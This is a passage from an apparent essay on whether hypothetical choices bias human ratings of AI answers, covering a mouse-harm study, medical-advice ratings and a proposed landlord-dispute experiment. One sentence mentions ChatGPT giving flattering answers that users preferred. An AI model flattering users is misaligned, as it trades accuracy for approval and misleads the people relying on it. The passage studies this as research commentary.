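A value model can be wrong about which people hold which values, or about how much support a choice has overall. The later experiments are fairly reassuring about the first problem, since imagined choices carry some information about real ones. The mouse study suggests that the second could be serious, at least for choices about causing harm.

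Many judgements of AI answers aren't hypothetical. Someone picking the funnier of two limericks is responding to real amusement. But a healthy rater comparing two replies to a stranger's question about chemotherapy has to imagine needing the answer. They might admire a blunt list of survival rates that they couldn't bear to read as a patient. Among AI answers, hypothetical bias is therefore most likely to matter for medical, legal and emotional advice, where the rater and the user are in very different situations. It should matter even more for sites like the Moral Machine, where the scenarios are entirely imaginary.

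The real choice also may not be the better guide. A person with 20 seconds to save five mice may act on an impulse they later regret, while an imagined case gives them time to think. ChatGPT users who liked a flattering answer were making real choices too, and OpenAI decided that it had given those choices too much weight. A developer has to decide whether to predict what people will choose or what they would endorse on reflection.

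No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether stakes change how people rate AI answers. PRISM came close, because participants continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, but it had no comparison group whose ratings had no effect. To test this properly, researchers could recruit people with a real problem, such as a dispute with a landlord, and show them two answers to their own question. Half would just say which answer was better, while the other half would know that only the system they chose would keep helping them. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference.
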